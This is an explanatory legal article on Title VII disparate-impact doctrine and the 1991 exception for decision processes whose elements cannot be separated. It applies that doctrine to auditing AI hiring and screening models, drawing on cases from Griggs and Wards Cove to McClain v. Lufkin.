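# Judging a Hiring Model as a Whole: The 1991 Disparate-Impact Rule and Audits of Systems Whose Parts Cannot Be Separated

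## Disparate-impact law and automated screening

In American employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than another, regardless of intent.

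A person who alleges disparate impact normally has to name the practice that caused the harm. This is easy when the practice is a typing test or a minimum height, but harder when the employer uses a screening model, which is trained on data to score, rank or reject job applicants. Since 1991, Title VII has contained an exception for decision processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis. Whether a screening model falls under this exception affects what a plaintiff must prove and how an employer should test its own system.

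### The Griggs case

Disparate impact entered American law with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a suit by thirteen Black employees of a power station in Draper, North Carolina. The station had five departments. Until July 1965, Duke Power practiced clear disparate treatment by employing Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid jobs paid less than the lowest-paid jobs in the other four.

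The lawsuit concerned the company's diploma and test requirements. Since 1955 the company had required a high-school education for new hires in any department except Labor. When it opened the other departments to Black workers in 1965, it began requiring a diploma for transfers out of Labor too. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted jobs outside Labor. Two months later it began to let existing employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

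Both requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no racial purpose behind them, so the Court of Appeals concluded that they were lawful. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer's good intent does not make a requirement lawful if it excludes a minority and is unrelated to the ability to do the job. The Court's figures on the racial gap came from outside the plant. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the same two tests.

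Duke Power could not show that either requirement predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company adopted them because it believed they would raise the general quality of the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they would. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotions without a diploma, which suggested that the rule did not predict good work. The Supreme Court added that employers could still use tests, so long as a test measured fitness for the particular job rather than general ability.

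The employees in *Griggs* could at least see what had kept them out. Duke Power had two written rules, one requiring a diploma and the other passing test scores, and the parties disputed whether those rules were justified.

### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote disparate-impact theory into the statute in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a claim has three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties.

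The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact. An imbalanced workforce is not enough by itself. If the employer demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

Once the plaintiff has shown that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ...". An employer that cannot show this loses. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, the EEOC explained that the practice must measure the skills needed for the particular job, not applicants' skills in general.

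If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a warehouse requires applicants to pass a physical agility test, and the test rejects far more women than men. A rejected woman would present the pass rates. The warehouse would answer with evidence that people who fail the test cannot do the work safely or efficiently. She might then reply that a shorter lifting test predicts performance about as well and rejects fewer women. An employer may therefore keep a practice that causes a large disparity if the practice is necessary and no better alternative is available. But business necessity is not a defence to a claim of disparate treatment.

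The EEOC advised that an employer may be responsible for a selection procedure that an outside vendor developed, even if the vendor had assured the employer that the tool would produce no disparity.

Federal agencies have stopped enforcing this part of the law. Under its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), the EEOC will neither begin nor continue disparate-impact litigation. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that private plaintiffs can still sue, because the statute and the case law stand and a June 2026 Justice Department opinion against the EEOC's reading of them lacks the force of law.

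### Measuring a disparity

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be to count as disparate impact. The usual measures start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage or get the job. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 120 men and 90 women pass, the selection rates are 12% and 9%.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 9 divided by 12, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a substantial difference. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted in 1978 and now plans to rescind. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Rescission would not change the statute, and the ratio can be calculated without the Guidelines.

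A ratio takes no account of the number of people behind it. With few applicants, two groups can have quite different pass rates by luck alone, much as ten tosses of a fair coin often give seven heads or more. A test of statistical significance deals with this. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of passing, and asks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would then turn up. For two selection rates the standard calculation is the two-proportion z:

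z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. In the example, p is 10.5% and the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 3 points, so z is about 2.2. Statisticians commonly call a gap significant when z exceeds 1.96, because luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

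With the same pass rates but only 200 people in each group, 24 men and 18 women pass. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 1.0, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The rates would have been equal if three fewer men and three more women had passed.

Selection rates can also satisfy the four-fifths rule when the difference between them is statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 12% and 10%, the ratio is 0.83 and z is about 4.5.

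| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% and 9% | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 12% and 9% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 12% and 10% | 0.83 | 4.5 |

That last case is the likely one for software that processes applications in bulk. The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that smaller differences can indicate a disparate impact when an employer makes a large number of selections. The rule can also mislead when the employer's conduct has discouraged members of one group from applying, because the calculation leaves those people out. The commission suggested that employers ask a vendor which standard it had used before relying on its claim that a tool was free of disparate impact. A large z is evidence that a gap is not due to chance, but the gap may still be small, since with enough applicants a difference of half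 a percentage point will be statistically significant.

### The hiring pipeline

A screening model is usually one part of a hiring pipeline, the sequence of steps from application to offer. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide the pipeline into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Sourcing builds the pool of candidates, and screening cuts it down to a number that people can interview. The average job posting attracts more than 100 candidates, according to Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*.

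In a typical hiring process, an applicant might fill in an online form and upload a resume. A program called a resume parser then extracts details such as job titles, dates and qualifications. Knockout questions remove anyone who lacks a fixed requirement, such as a driving licence, and the screening model scores the remaining applicants. A recruiter looks at the applicants above some score, or works down a ranked list until there are enough people to interview.

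Each step affects what later steps receive. If the parser misreads an unusual layout, the model may receive a record with no work history. If a knockout question removes 300 of 1,000 women, the model's selection rate for women is calculated from the remaining 700, while the rate for the whole pipeline is still calculated from all 1,000. If the recruiter reads down a list and stops, the stopping point acts as a cutoff, even though nobody chose it in advance.

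### How a screening model works

To build a screening model, a developer needs data on people whose outcomes are known. These may be past applicants, with a record of whom the employer hired, or current employees, with their sales figures, annual reviews or length of service. The outcome the model predicts is called the target. The information about each person is called the features, such as years of experience, answers to a questionnaire, the words in a resume, or measurements from a video interview or a game. When Raghavan and colleagues examined the websites of 18 assessment vendors in April 2019, they found that 11 used questions, six analysed video interviews and six used games. Some vendors offered several of these. Some built a model from the client's employee data, while others sold one ready-made.

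During training, a computer searches for a formula that reproduces the known outcomes. It starts with arbitrary settings, compares the formula's predictions with what happened, adjusts the settings to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The developer then locks the settings. The formula converts a new applicant's features into a score, such as an estimated 64% chance of a good performance review. The employer passes applicants who meet a cutoff, such as 60%, or passes the top 50. Moving the cutoff can change the impact ratio even when every score stays the same.

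This procedure can produce a disparity even if nobody intends to discriminate and the developer leaves race and sex out of the features. One source is the target. If past managers preferred men, a model that accurately predicts whom they would have hired will reproduce that preference. Using performance data avoids this problem, but supervisors' ratings can also be biased, and they exist only for people who were hired. The remaining features can also act as proxies for the ones left out. Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages may correlate heavily with a migration background, and that the pitch and quality of a voice can act as a proxy for gender. They also describe a feedback loop in which decisions about today's employees, including dismissals, become the data for tomorrow's model.

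The formula can be as simple as a weighted score, in which each feature earns a fixed number of points and the points are added up. An employer might give two points for each year of experience, five for a professional licence and three for a relevant degree, with a cutoff of twelve. An applicant with four years of experience and a licence scores thirteen and passes. Without the licence, the same applicant would score eight and fail. Whether the points come from a manager's judgment or from training a model, anyone who has the list can see that a licence adds the same five points for every applicant who holds one.

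Instead of using a list of points, a neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate calculations. Each unit in a layer uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then transforms the total, for example by replacing it with zero if it is negative. Because of these transformations, each feature's contribution depends on the other features. Four years of experience might raise one applicant's score by a lot, leave a second's unchanged, and lower the score of a third whose other qualifications resemble those of a recent graduate. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and few of them correspond to anything a recruiter would recognise as a hiring criterion.

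A language model is a very large neural network that developers train on text, at first to predict the next word. An employer can give it a job description and a resume and ask it to rate the match out of 100. The model may never have been trained on the employer's own records, and its input need not have columns for experience or licences, because it reads the text itself, including the phrasing and the order of the sections. A rejected applicant can say that the employer used a language model, but will find it harder than the workers at Duke Power did to name the requirement they failed to meet.

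## The duty to name a particular practice, and the 1991 exception

The rule that a plaintiff must name a particular practice took shape in a dispute over promotions at a bank in Fort Worth, Texas. Clara Watson, a Black teller there, sought four promotions to supervisor in 1980 and 1981, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for these jobs. It relied on the judgment of supervisors, all of them white, who knew the candidates. One testified that "fifty or a hundred things" might enter into a promotion decision, and that he could not give any of them a specific weight.

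In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim against subjective employment decisions. All eight justices who took part agreed. If disparate-impact claims had covered only fixed tests and rules, Duke Power could have added a short interview to its diploma and test requirements, called the whole system subjective, and escaped the claim in *Griggs*.

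The justices disagreed about proof. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for a plurality of four, not a majority, so this part of her opinion did not bind lower courts. An employer can often defend a written test with a validation study, which checks whether scores predict job performance, but a supervisor's sense of who is loyal or tactful is much harder to validate. The plurality feared that if plaintiffs could challenge such judgments with statistics alone, cautious employers would quietly hire by quota, although Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

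As a safeguard, the plurality made the plaintiff responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific employment practices" behind a disparity and proving that those practices caused it. The plurality admitted that this would sometimes be harder when the criteria were subjective. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two others, replied in a footnote that the requirement could not protect an employer whose selection process was too poorly defined for anyone to identify a criterion.

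### The cannery workers' figures

A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the plurality's rule a year later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). The defendants were two companies that ran salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska during the summer runs. For unskilled work on the canning lines, they hired mostly Filipinos, through a union local, and Alaska Natives from nearby villages. Most of the other jobs, such as machinist, carpenter and bookkeeper, counted as skilled, and nearly all of them paid more. The companies filled these jobs over the winter, mainly with white workers hired through offices in Washington and Oregon. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls.

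Nonwhite cannery workers sued in 1974. They blamed several practices for keeping them out of the better jobs, including preferences for hiring relatives and rehiring former employees, separate hiring channels, a lack of objective criteria and a practice of not promoting from within.

The Court of Appeals accepted a comparison between the two parts of the workforce as initial proof of disparate impact. At one cannery, nonwhite workers held 52% of the line jobs but were about 17% of new hires for medical jobs and 15% for office jobs. Between 1971 and 1980, the Bumble Bee cannery hired 443 people for its machinist and boat departments, only three of whom were nonwhite.

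By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that this was the wrong comparison. The racial mix of the people who hold a job should normally be compared with that of qualified people in the labour market, or of qualified applicants. Few line workers were qualified to work as electricians or doctors. Even for the unskilled jobs outside the canning lines, the group was too broad, because most line workers had not sought those jobs, and too narrow, because many other people could do them.

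Suppose 100 qualified people apply for office jobs, 15 of them nonwhite, and the company hires 20, three of them nonwhite. It has hired 20% of the applicants in each group, so its hiring has no disparate impact, even though nonwhite workers make up only 15% of the new office staff. The number of nonwhite workers on the canning lines does not change that.

The majority added that the companies could have closed much of the gap if they had stopped recruiting line workers through the union, without changing how they filled the better jobs. It also repeated its fear of quotas. If an imbalance between two parts of a workforce were enough, any employer with one might have to defend all its hiring methods in court, and many would find it cheaper to keep the same racial mix in every department.

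Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had undervalued the workers' evidence. Census figures for Alaska and the west coast covered millions of people who would never take a seasonal job at a remote cannery, whereas the line workers had shown they were willing to. He conceded that a racially divided workforce might not prove a case by itself, but thought it helped explain the effect of the hiring practices. For example, the companies spread news of the better jobs by word of mouth while they housed most of the white and nonwhite workers separately.

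### The demand to isolate each practice

Because the U.S. Supreme Court was sending the case back, it went beyond the faulty statistics and told the lower courts what to require if the workers returned with better ones. The workers had offered one set of figures against all the practices together. The Court required them to show that each challenged practice had a significantly disparate impact. It had held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced workforce does not excuse a harmful practice, and the majority reasoned that an unbalanced workforce should likewise not be enough for a plaintiff to win. Otherwise, employers might be liable for disparities with innocent causes.

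The preference for relatives shows what such proof could look like. Of 349 relatives hired into four upper-level departments between 1970 and 1975, 332 were white. The majority accepted that workers could challenge a practice like this one if they proved that it existed and had its own disparate impact. A general lack of objective criteria would be much harder to isolate.

The majority rejected the complaint that this asked too much of plaintiffs. It said they could obtain an employer's records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and that the Uniform Guidelines required employers to keep records on the individual components of a selection process wherever the overall selection rates differed significantly. Neither answer helped the cannery workers, because nobody disputed that the companies had failed to preserve such records, and the majority acknowledged in a footnote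 that the record-keeping rules might exempt seasonal jobs. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, which would also remove the record-keeping duty the majority relied on.

Stevens's legal objection was about causation. In an ordinary injury case, the plaintiff must link the injury to something the defendant did, but need not show that it was the only or main cause. On that view, evidence of several questionable practices should strengthen a claim, but the majority's rule gave the workers more to prove with each one. Blackmun added that it was impossible in this case to prove the effect of each practice statistically.

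Even when the records are complete, two requirements can together produce a disparity that neither produces alone, as Paetzold and Willborn (1996) pointed out in *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants face a test and a diploma rule, and each requirement would exclude 20 people from each group. Each requirement alone has an impact ratio of 1. If the 20 white applicants who fail the test are the same 20 who lack a diploma, 80 white applicants meet both requirements. If the 20 Black applicants who fail the test all have diplomas, only 60 Black applicants meet both. The combined impact ratio is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75, but a plaintiff who had to show that each requirement caused a disparity would have trouble doing so.

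The majority's concern was still reasonable. If a plaintiff shows only a workforce total, the employer does not know which practice to defend, and a court that rules against the employer does not know which one to forbid. The federal government, which supported the companies, suggested a compromise. In a brief that Stevens quoted, it recognised that a selection rule might combine several factors into one decision, and said that if a plaintiff could not challenge each factor, "that decision may be challenged (and defended) as a whole". The majority did not adopt this qualification, but Congress enacted something close to it two years later.

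### The vetoed bill and the compromise

Congress first tried to undo the decision with the Civil Rights Act of 1990, which would generally have let a plaintiff challenge a "group of employment practices" without showing which practice was responsible. An unenacted version of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* used the same phrase and defined it as a combination of employment practices. Almost any hiring pipeline would fit that definition because it combines several steps. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, urged Congress to pass the 1990 bill with some modifications. President George H. W. Bush called it a quota bill and vetoed it, and Congress failed to override the veto.

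Negotiators for the Senate and the White House settled on different language on the night of 24 October 1991. The agreed text dropped the idea of a group of practices and required a plaintiff to show that each challenged practice caused a disparity, unless the elements of the decision process could not be separated. The bill became law on 21 November. Selmi (2012) counts eight Supreme Court decisions that the Act overturned or repudiated. In the findings of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Congress blamed *Wards Cove* by name for weakening civil rights protections.

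The Act did not help the cannery workers themselves. A clause in the compromise text, printed in the Congressional Record (1991), excluded disparate-impact cases filed before March 1975 and first decided after October 1983, and their case met both conditions.

### The text of the exception

The new rules became 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1). Their central verb is "demonstrate", which Congress defined as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A party must therefore produce evidence and convince the court. The clauses divide these burdens as follows.

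| Clause | Who must demonstrate it | What that party must demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| (A)(i) | Plaintiff | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact |
| (A)(i) | Employer | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
| (A)(ii) and (C) | Plaintiff | A less discriminatory alternative exists, which the employer refuses to adopt |
| (B)(i), general rule | Plaintiff | Each challenged practice causes a disparate impact |
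| (B)(i), exception | Plaintiff | The elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis |
| (B)(ii) | Employer | A specific practice does not cause the disparity, and so needs no justification |

The 1991 exception, in the second half of clause (B)(i), applies when the plaintiff convinces the court that elements of a respondent's "decisionmaking process" are "not capable of separation for analysis". The process may then "be analyzed as one employment practice". The plaintiff has the burden of proof, although the employer will usually know far more about the process than a rejected applicant does. A judge decides the question, because the 1991 Act lets a plaintiff demand a jury only when seeking damages for intentional discrimination.

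Congress did not define "elements". In *Wards Cove*, the Court wanted proof about "specific elements" of the companies' hiring process, meaning practices such as nepotism and separate hiring channels. If the statute uses the word in the same way, an element is a practice that a plaintiff might otherwise have challenged individually. But clause (B) also uses the phrases "particular challenged employment practice" and "specific employment practice", and lawyers usually assume that different words in a statute have different meanings. "Elements" could therefore be broader and include the criteria within a single interview or test.

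A "respondent" can be an employer, an employment agency, a union or a training programme. The plaintiff has to describe how the respondent makes decisions, so a count of employees by race is not enough. The text does not specify where a decision process begins and ends. It might be the entire hiring pipeline, or one stage, such as an interview, in a pipeline whose other stages are easy to measure.

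Under the ordinary meaning of "not capable," a plaintiff has to show more than that the employer never measured the elements or that measuring them would be expensive. The standard is harder to apply when records are missing. If an employer kept records only of its final decisions, the elements may have been separable when it made those decisions but inseparable by the time of trial, and courts have since had to decide whether this meets the standard.

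The separation must also be "for analysis", and the clause's opening words identify that analysis as showing that a practice causes a disparate impact. Steps taken at different times can therefore be inseparable for this purpose. If a manager reads a resume on Monday, interviews the applicant on Tuesday and records only a single yes or no, nobody can calculate a selection rate for the resume review. But if an interviewer scores five qualities during one conversation, a statistician can compare men's and women's results on each quality.

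A plaintiff who satisfies the exception must still prove disparate impact. The process as a whole is treated as the particular employment practice, and the plaintiff must show that it caused the disparity, using the kind of proper comparison that was missing in *Wards Cove*. Suppose the manager in the last example considers 400 men and 400 women and selects 60 men and 36 women. The selection rates are 15% and 9%, the impact ratio is 0.6 and z is about 2.6. The plaintiff can present those figures without saying whether the resumes or the interviews caused the disparity. The employer must then justify the process as a whole.

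Clause (B)(ii) gives the employer a possible reply, but an employer that isolates one element to clear it also supplies evidence that the process can be separated, contrary to the exception's premise. That evidence may help the employer, because the plaintiff might then have to prove the effect of each remaining element.

### What Congress changed and what it kept

The 1991 Act mainly changed the employer's defence. Under *Wards Cove* an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. The practice had to serve legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. Since 1991 the employer has had to persuade the court that the practice is "job related" and consistent with "business necessity", terms that Congress tied to *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*.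 Courts must judge less discriminatory alternatives under the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

The duty to name a practice survived as the general rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Justice Department opinion from June 2026, likewise concludes that Congress overrode the decision on the burden of persuasion but left the requirement of specific causation in place. The opinion would apply that requirement strictly, from the plaintiff's first written complaint onwards, and would have plaintiffs show that the challenged practice, rather than the employer's other practices or outside factors, caused the disparity. This is a fair account of the general rule, but it is less useful for a case under the exception, in which the plaintiff has shown that nobody can separate one element's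 effect from another's.

Congress also did not write a new rule about which groups to compare, so the majority's preference for comparisons with qualified applicants or a qualified labour market still applies to whole-process analysis.

### The memorandum on functionally integrated practices

When a statute is unclear, American courts sometimes consult its legislative history, such as committee reports and speeches in Congress. Section 105(b) of the Act forbids them to rely on any legislative history except one interpretive memorandum of 25 October 1991 (Congressional Record, volume 137, page S15276) for provisions on three subjects from *Wards Cove*: business necessity, alternative business practices and "cumulation". The exception concerns cumulation, which means adding together the effects of several practices.

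The restriction mattered because supporters of the compromise wanted different things from it. On the day the memorandum appeared, the Democratic majority leader, George Mitchell, told the Senate that the agreement overturned *Wards Cove*. The Republican leader, Bob Dole, said that the agreement's language on the case might be too broad for some people and too narrow for others. Section 105(b) bars courts from using either speech to interpret the exception.

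Senator John Danforth, a Republican who had led the negotiations, placed the memorandum in the Congressional Record. It has two substantive paragraphs, one of which bases the meaning of business necessity on the earlier cases. The other concerns "functionally-integrated practices", meaning components of a single criterion, standard, test or method of administration, and allows a court to analyse them as one employment practice. The memorandum's example is the height and weight requirements in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977).

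In that case Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. The state defended both rules as measures of strength. Nationally, the height rule would have excluded about 33% of women and the weight rule about 22%. Together they would have excluded about 41%, less than the sum of the two, because roughly 14% of women fell below both minimums. Far fewer men fell below either minimum.

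Anyone with a table of heights and weights could therefore have measured the effect of each requirement separately. Yet the negotiators chose the two requirements as their example of practices that a court may treat as one. Both served the same purpose, as proxies for strength. The memorandum's idea of functional integration thus differs from the statute's idea of inseparability, which depends on whether the elements can be analysed separately. A supervisor who silently weighs experience, loyalty and manner may be using three unrelated criteria, but a statistician cannot separate their effects when only a single decision is recorded.

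| Selection process | Do the parts serve one criterion? | Can their effects be measured separately? | Possible ground for treating it as one practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height and weight, both used to measure strength | Yes | Yes | Functional integration |
| A supervisor's unrecorded weighing of several qualities | No | No | Inseparability |
| A diploma rule and a typing test, with results recorded for each | No | Yes | None |

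An employer could argue that the memorandum narrows the exception to inseparable elements that belong to one criterion or test. The memorandum is the only legislative history that a court may use, and its narrower wording suits a compromise meant to calm fears of quotas. But the enacted text does not require a common criterion, and the memorandum does not limit whole-process analysis to practices that have one. The memorandum's own example, height and weight, would fail the statutory test if a court applied it literally. The memorandum therefore makes more sense as a description of what can count as a single practice than as a definition of inseparability. A plaintiff can rely on functional integration when challenging several components of one test, and on the words of the statute when challenging unrelated criteria that nobody can separate.

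### Claims based on age

The exception is part of Title VII, which does not cover age. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over. Paetzold and Willborn noted that Congress did not add the new disparate-impact language to that act or to the Fair Housing Act. Congress did consider the age act, since the 1991 compromise changed the rules on when plaintiffs must sue under it.

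In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims, but that *Wards Cove* still governs them because the 1991 amendments had not changed that statute. Jackson, Mississippi, had raised the pay of its police officers to bring starting salaries up to the regional average. Officers with less than five years' service received proportionately larger raises than those with more, and most officers over 40 had served longer than five years. A group of older officers sued and lost, partly because they had attacked the pay plan in general and had not identified a specific test, requirement or practice within it that harmed older workers.

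The employer's defence also differs in an age case. The employer can rely on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to establish than business necessity, although the Court held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) that the employer has the burden of proving it.

Two people rejected by the same hiring process may therefore face different requirements. A woman who alleges sex discrimination can ask the court to treat the process as one practice if she proves that its elements cannot be separated. A 58-year-old man who alleges age discrimination cannot rely on that provision. He can still argue that the process itself is the specific practice he is challenging, much as Clara Watson challenged the bank's reliance on its supervisors' judgment, but he would have to do so under *Wards Cove*.

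## How courts decide whether a process can be separated

Congress did not explain when a decision process cannot be separated, so judges have decided case by case. They have relied on three main grounds: managers used no fixed criteria, the criteria overlapped or interacted, or the records were too poor to test the parts. The first ground concerns the process itself, and the second mostly does too. The third concerns the evidence, and an employer can fix poor records without changing how it chooses people. Courts often fail to distinguish these grounds, as in a lawsuit over promotions at a Texas factory.

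### Promotions at Lufkin Industries

Lufkin Industries, a Texas manufacturer, had about 1,500 workers in four divisions, including a foundry. Sylvester McClain, an employee since 1972, and Buford Thomas sued on behalf of about 700 current and former Black employees, alleging that the company's largely white supervisors used their discretion over job assignments and promotions in a way that harmed Black workers. After a trial without a jury, the district court ruled for the workers and awarded them more than $3.4 million in back pay. The company appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Chief Judge Edith Jones wrote the appeals court's opinion in *McClain v. Lufkin Industries, Inc.* (2008).

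For hourly jobs, an agreement with three unions required the company to post a bid sheet for each opening and made seniority the main criterion. But the agreement let the company choose based on ability regardless of seniority, and its vice president for human resources agreed that judging ability was subjective. The workers presented evidence that about half of all promotions went to someone other than the most senior bidder. A promoted worker then had a ten-day trial period, and the company had no written guidelines for deciding who passed.

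Even the criteria that looked objective depended on supervisors. A computer tracked attendance, but one worker testified that a supervisor could protect a worker's record by leaving them off the schedule or recording an absence as vacation. Supervisors also decided which rule violations to write up and whom to train. McClain testified that white managers gave extra training to the people they wanted for a job, who then became the best-qualified candidates. For salaried jobs, managers knew of no guidelines and mostly relied on interviews.

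### The company's proposed separations

Lufkin argued that the workers could have isolated its seniority rule by leaving out the promotions that went to the most senior candidate. Jones rejected this because the workers were challenging the managers' freedom to decide when seniority counted.

Suppose the most senior bidder is white for 100 jobs and Black for another 100. Managers promote 80 of the senior white bidders and 40 of the senior Black bidders, so they pass over 20% of the white bidders and 60% of the Black bidders. An analyst who drops the 120 promotions that followed seniority cannot calculate either percentage.

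With accurate bid sheets, though, an analyst could have made that comparison at Lufkin and measured one element of the process, the decision to depart from seniority. The managers' discretion ruled out the separation the company proposed, but not every separation.

The company also wanted to exclude workers who had missed promotions because of poor attendance, but this failed for a similar reason. A supervisor who hid one worker's absences and recorded another's had already exercised the kind of discretion the workers were challenging.

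Finally, Lufkin said the bid sheets would show whether Black workers bid less often, lacked minimum qualifications more often, failed tests or declined promotions. But the trial judge rejected the company's bid database as incomplete and unreliable. Lufkin had built it for the lawsuit, and more than half of the promotions were missing from it.

Jones acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit had never set out the precise conditions for inseparability. She treated the trial judge's conclusion as a finding of fact, which an appeals court overturns only for clear error, and she found none. The court therefore did not decide whether discretion would have been enough if the company had kept good records. Under this standard, two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about similar companies and an appeals court could uphold both.

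### The shortfall and the remedy

Because the bid data were unreliable, the workers' statistician, Richard Drogin, built hypothetical pools of employees eligible for promotion. He calculated how many promotions Black employees would have received if promotions had matched their share of each pool. They received 127 fewer hourly promotions than expected, a shortfall of 7.61 standard deviations, and about nine fewer salaried promotions, a shortfall of 2.02. The standard-deviation figures are on the same scale as z, so luck alone would produce a gap as large as the hourly one less than once in a trillion times, and one as large as the salaried one about 4% of the time.

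Lufkin's statistician used the bid data and found no significant disparity. The trial judge believed Drogin, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that choice, although Jones agreed with the company that reliable data on actual applicants would have been better. Drogin's pools did not account for some qualifications, such as education, and differences in these could explain some of the shortfall. But the court held that a plaintiff's analysis need not include every measurable variable.

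The Fifth Circuit upheld the company's liability for promotions. It threw out a separate claim about assigning new employees to the foundry because neither McClain nor Thomas had properly raised it with the EEOC. It also sent the damages back for recalculation. Because the class had far more members than there were lost promotions, the trial court was to estimate the wages lost with each promotion and divide the total among the workers.

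The Fifth Circuit also vacated the trial judge's injunction because it was too vague to enforce. The injunction had ordered Lufkin to "cease and desist all racially biased assignment and promotion practices" and to ensure that Black employees received "an equitable proportion of promotions". Jones remarked that it is "especially difficult to craft an adequate remedial order" when the plaintiffs have not had to pinpoint the practices responsible.

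If a court finds a height requirement unlawful, it can order the employer to drop it. At Lufkin, the trial judge would have had to specify how supervisors should judge ability, distribute training and record absences, although nobody had shown how much each contributed to the shortfall. An order to produce an equitable proportion of promotions avoids that difficulty, but it comes close to the quotas the plurality feared in *Watson*.

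### Discretion without fixed criteria

Jones turned to trial courts for guidance on inseparability. In *Stender v. Lucky Stores* (1992), a federal court in California excused the plaintiffs from identifying which parts of a grocery chain's promotion system were harmful. The passage she quoted describes a system with no uniform criteria, in which managers had wide discretion, did not follow set procedures and often had no written policies or reasons for their decisions. In *Butler v. Home Depot* (1997), another California case, store managers judged candidates' qualifications subjectively, without written criteria. The court also found that process inseparable.

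If managers apply no stable criteria, an analyst cannot isolate a rule even with a perfect record of every candidate. This makes pervasive discretion the strongest ground for the exception. The *Stender* description also includes missing paperwork, which is weaker evidence. A manager who always prefers candidates with a college degree has a criterion even if no one wrote it down, and an analyst with the candidates' files could detect the preference and measure its effect on Black and white candidates.

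The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has been less willing to treat discretion as inseparable. In *Davis v. Cintas Corp* (2013), a woman sued the uniform company Cintas after it twice rejected her for a sales job. According to her expert, the location where she applied hired 78 men and two women for that job between 1999 and 2004, although women made up about a quarter of the applicants. She challenged the subjective steps in Cintas's hiring process, which the company called the Meticulous Hiring System.

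The court held that the plaintiff could not challenge the hiring system itself. According to JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Refusal to Certify Disparate Impact Sex Discrimination Case*, she could challenge the subjective steps together only if they were too intertwined to separate. Her argument failed because different managers had conducted different interviews under different guidelines.

Variation among managers counted against the plaintiff in the Cintas case, but in the Home Depot case it was part of the reason the court treated the process as one practice. The structure of the two processes may explain the difference. Cintas had distinct steps, so an analyst could in principle count the men and women who passed each one. Home Depot left the decision to store managers, and the court had no comparable steps to examine.

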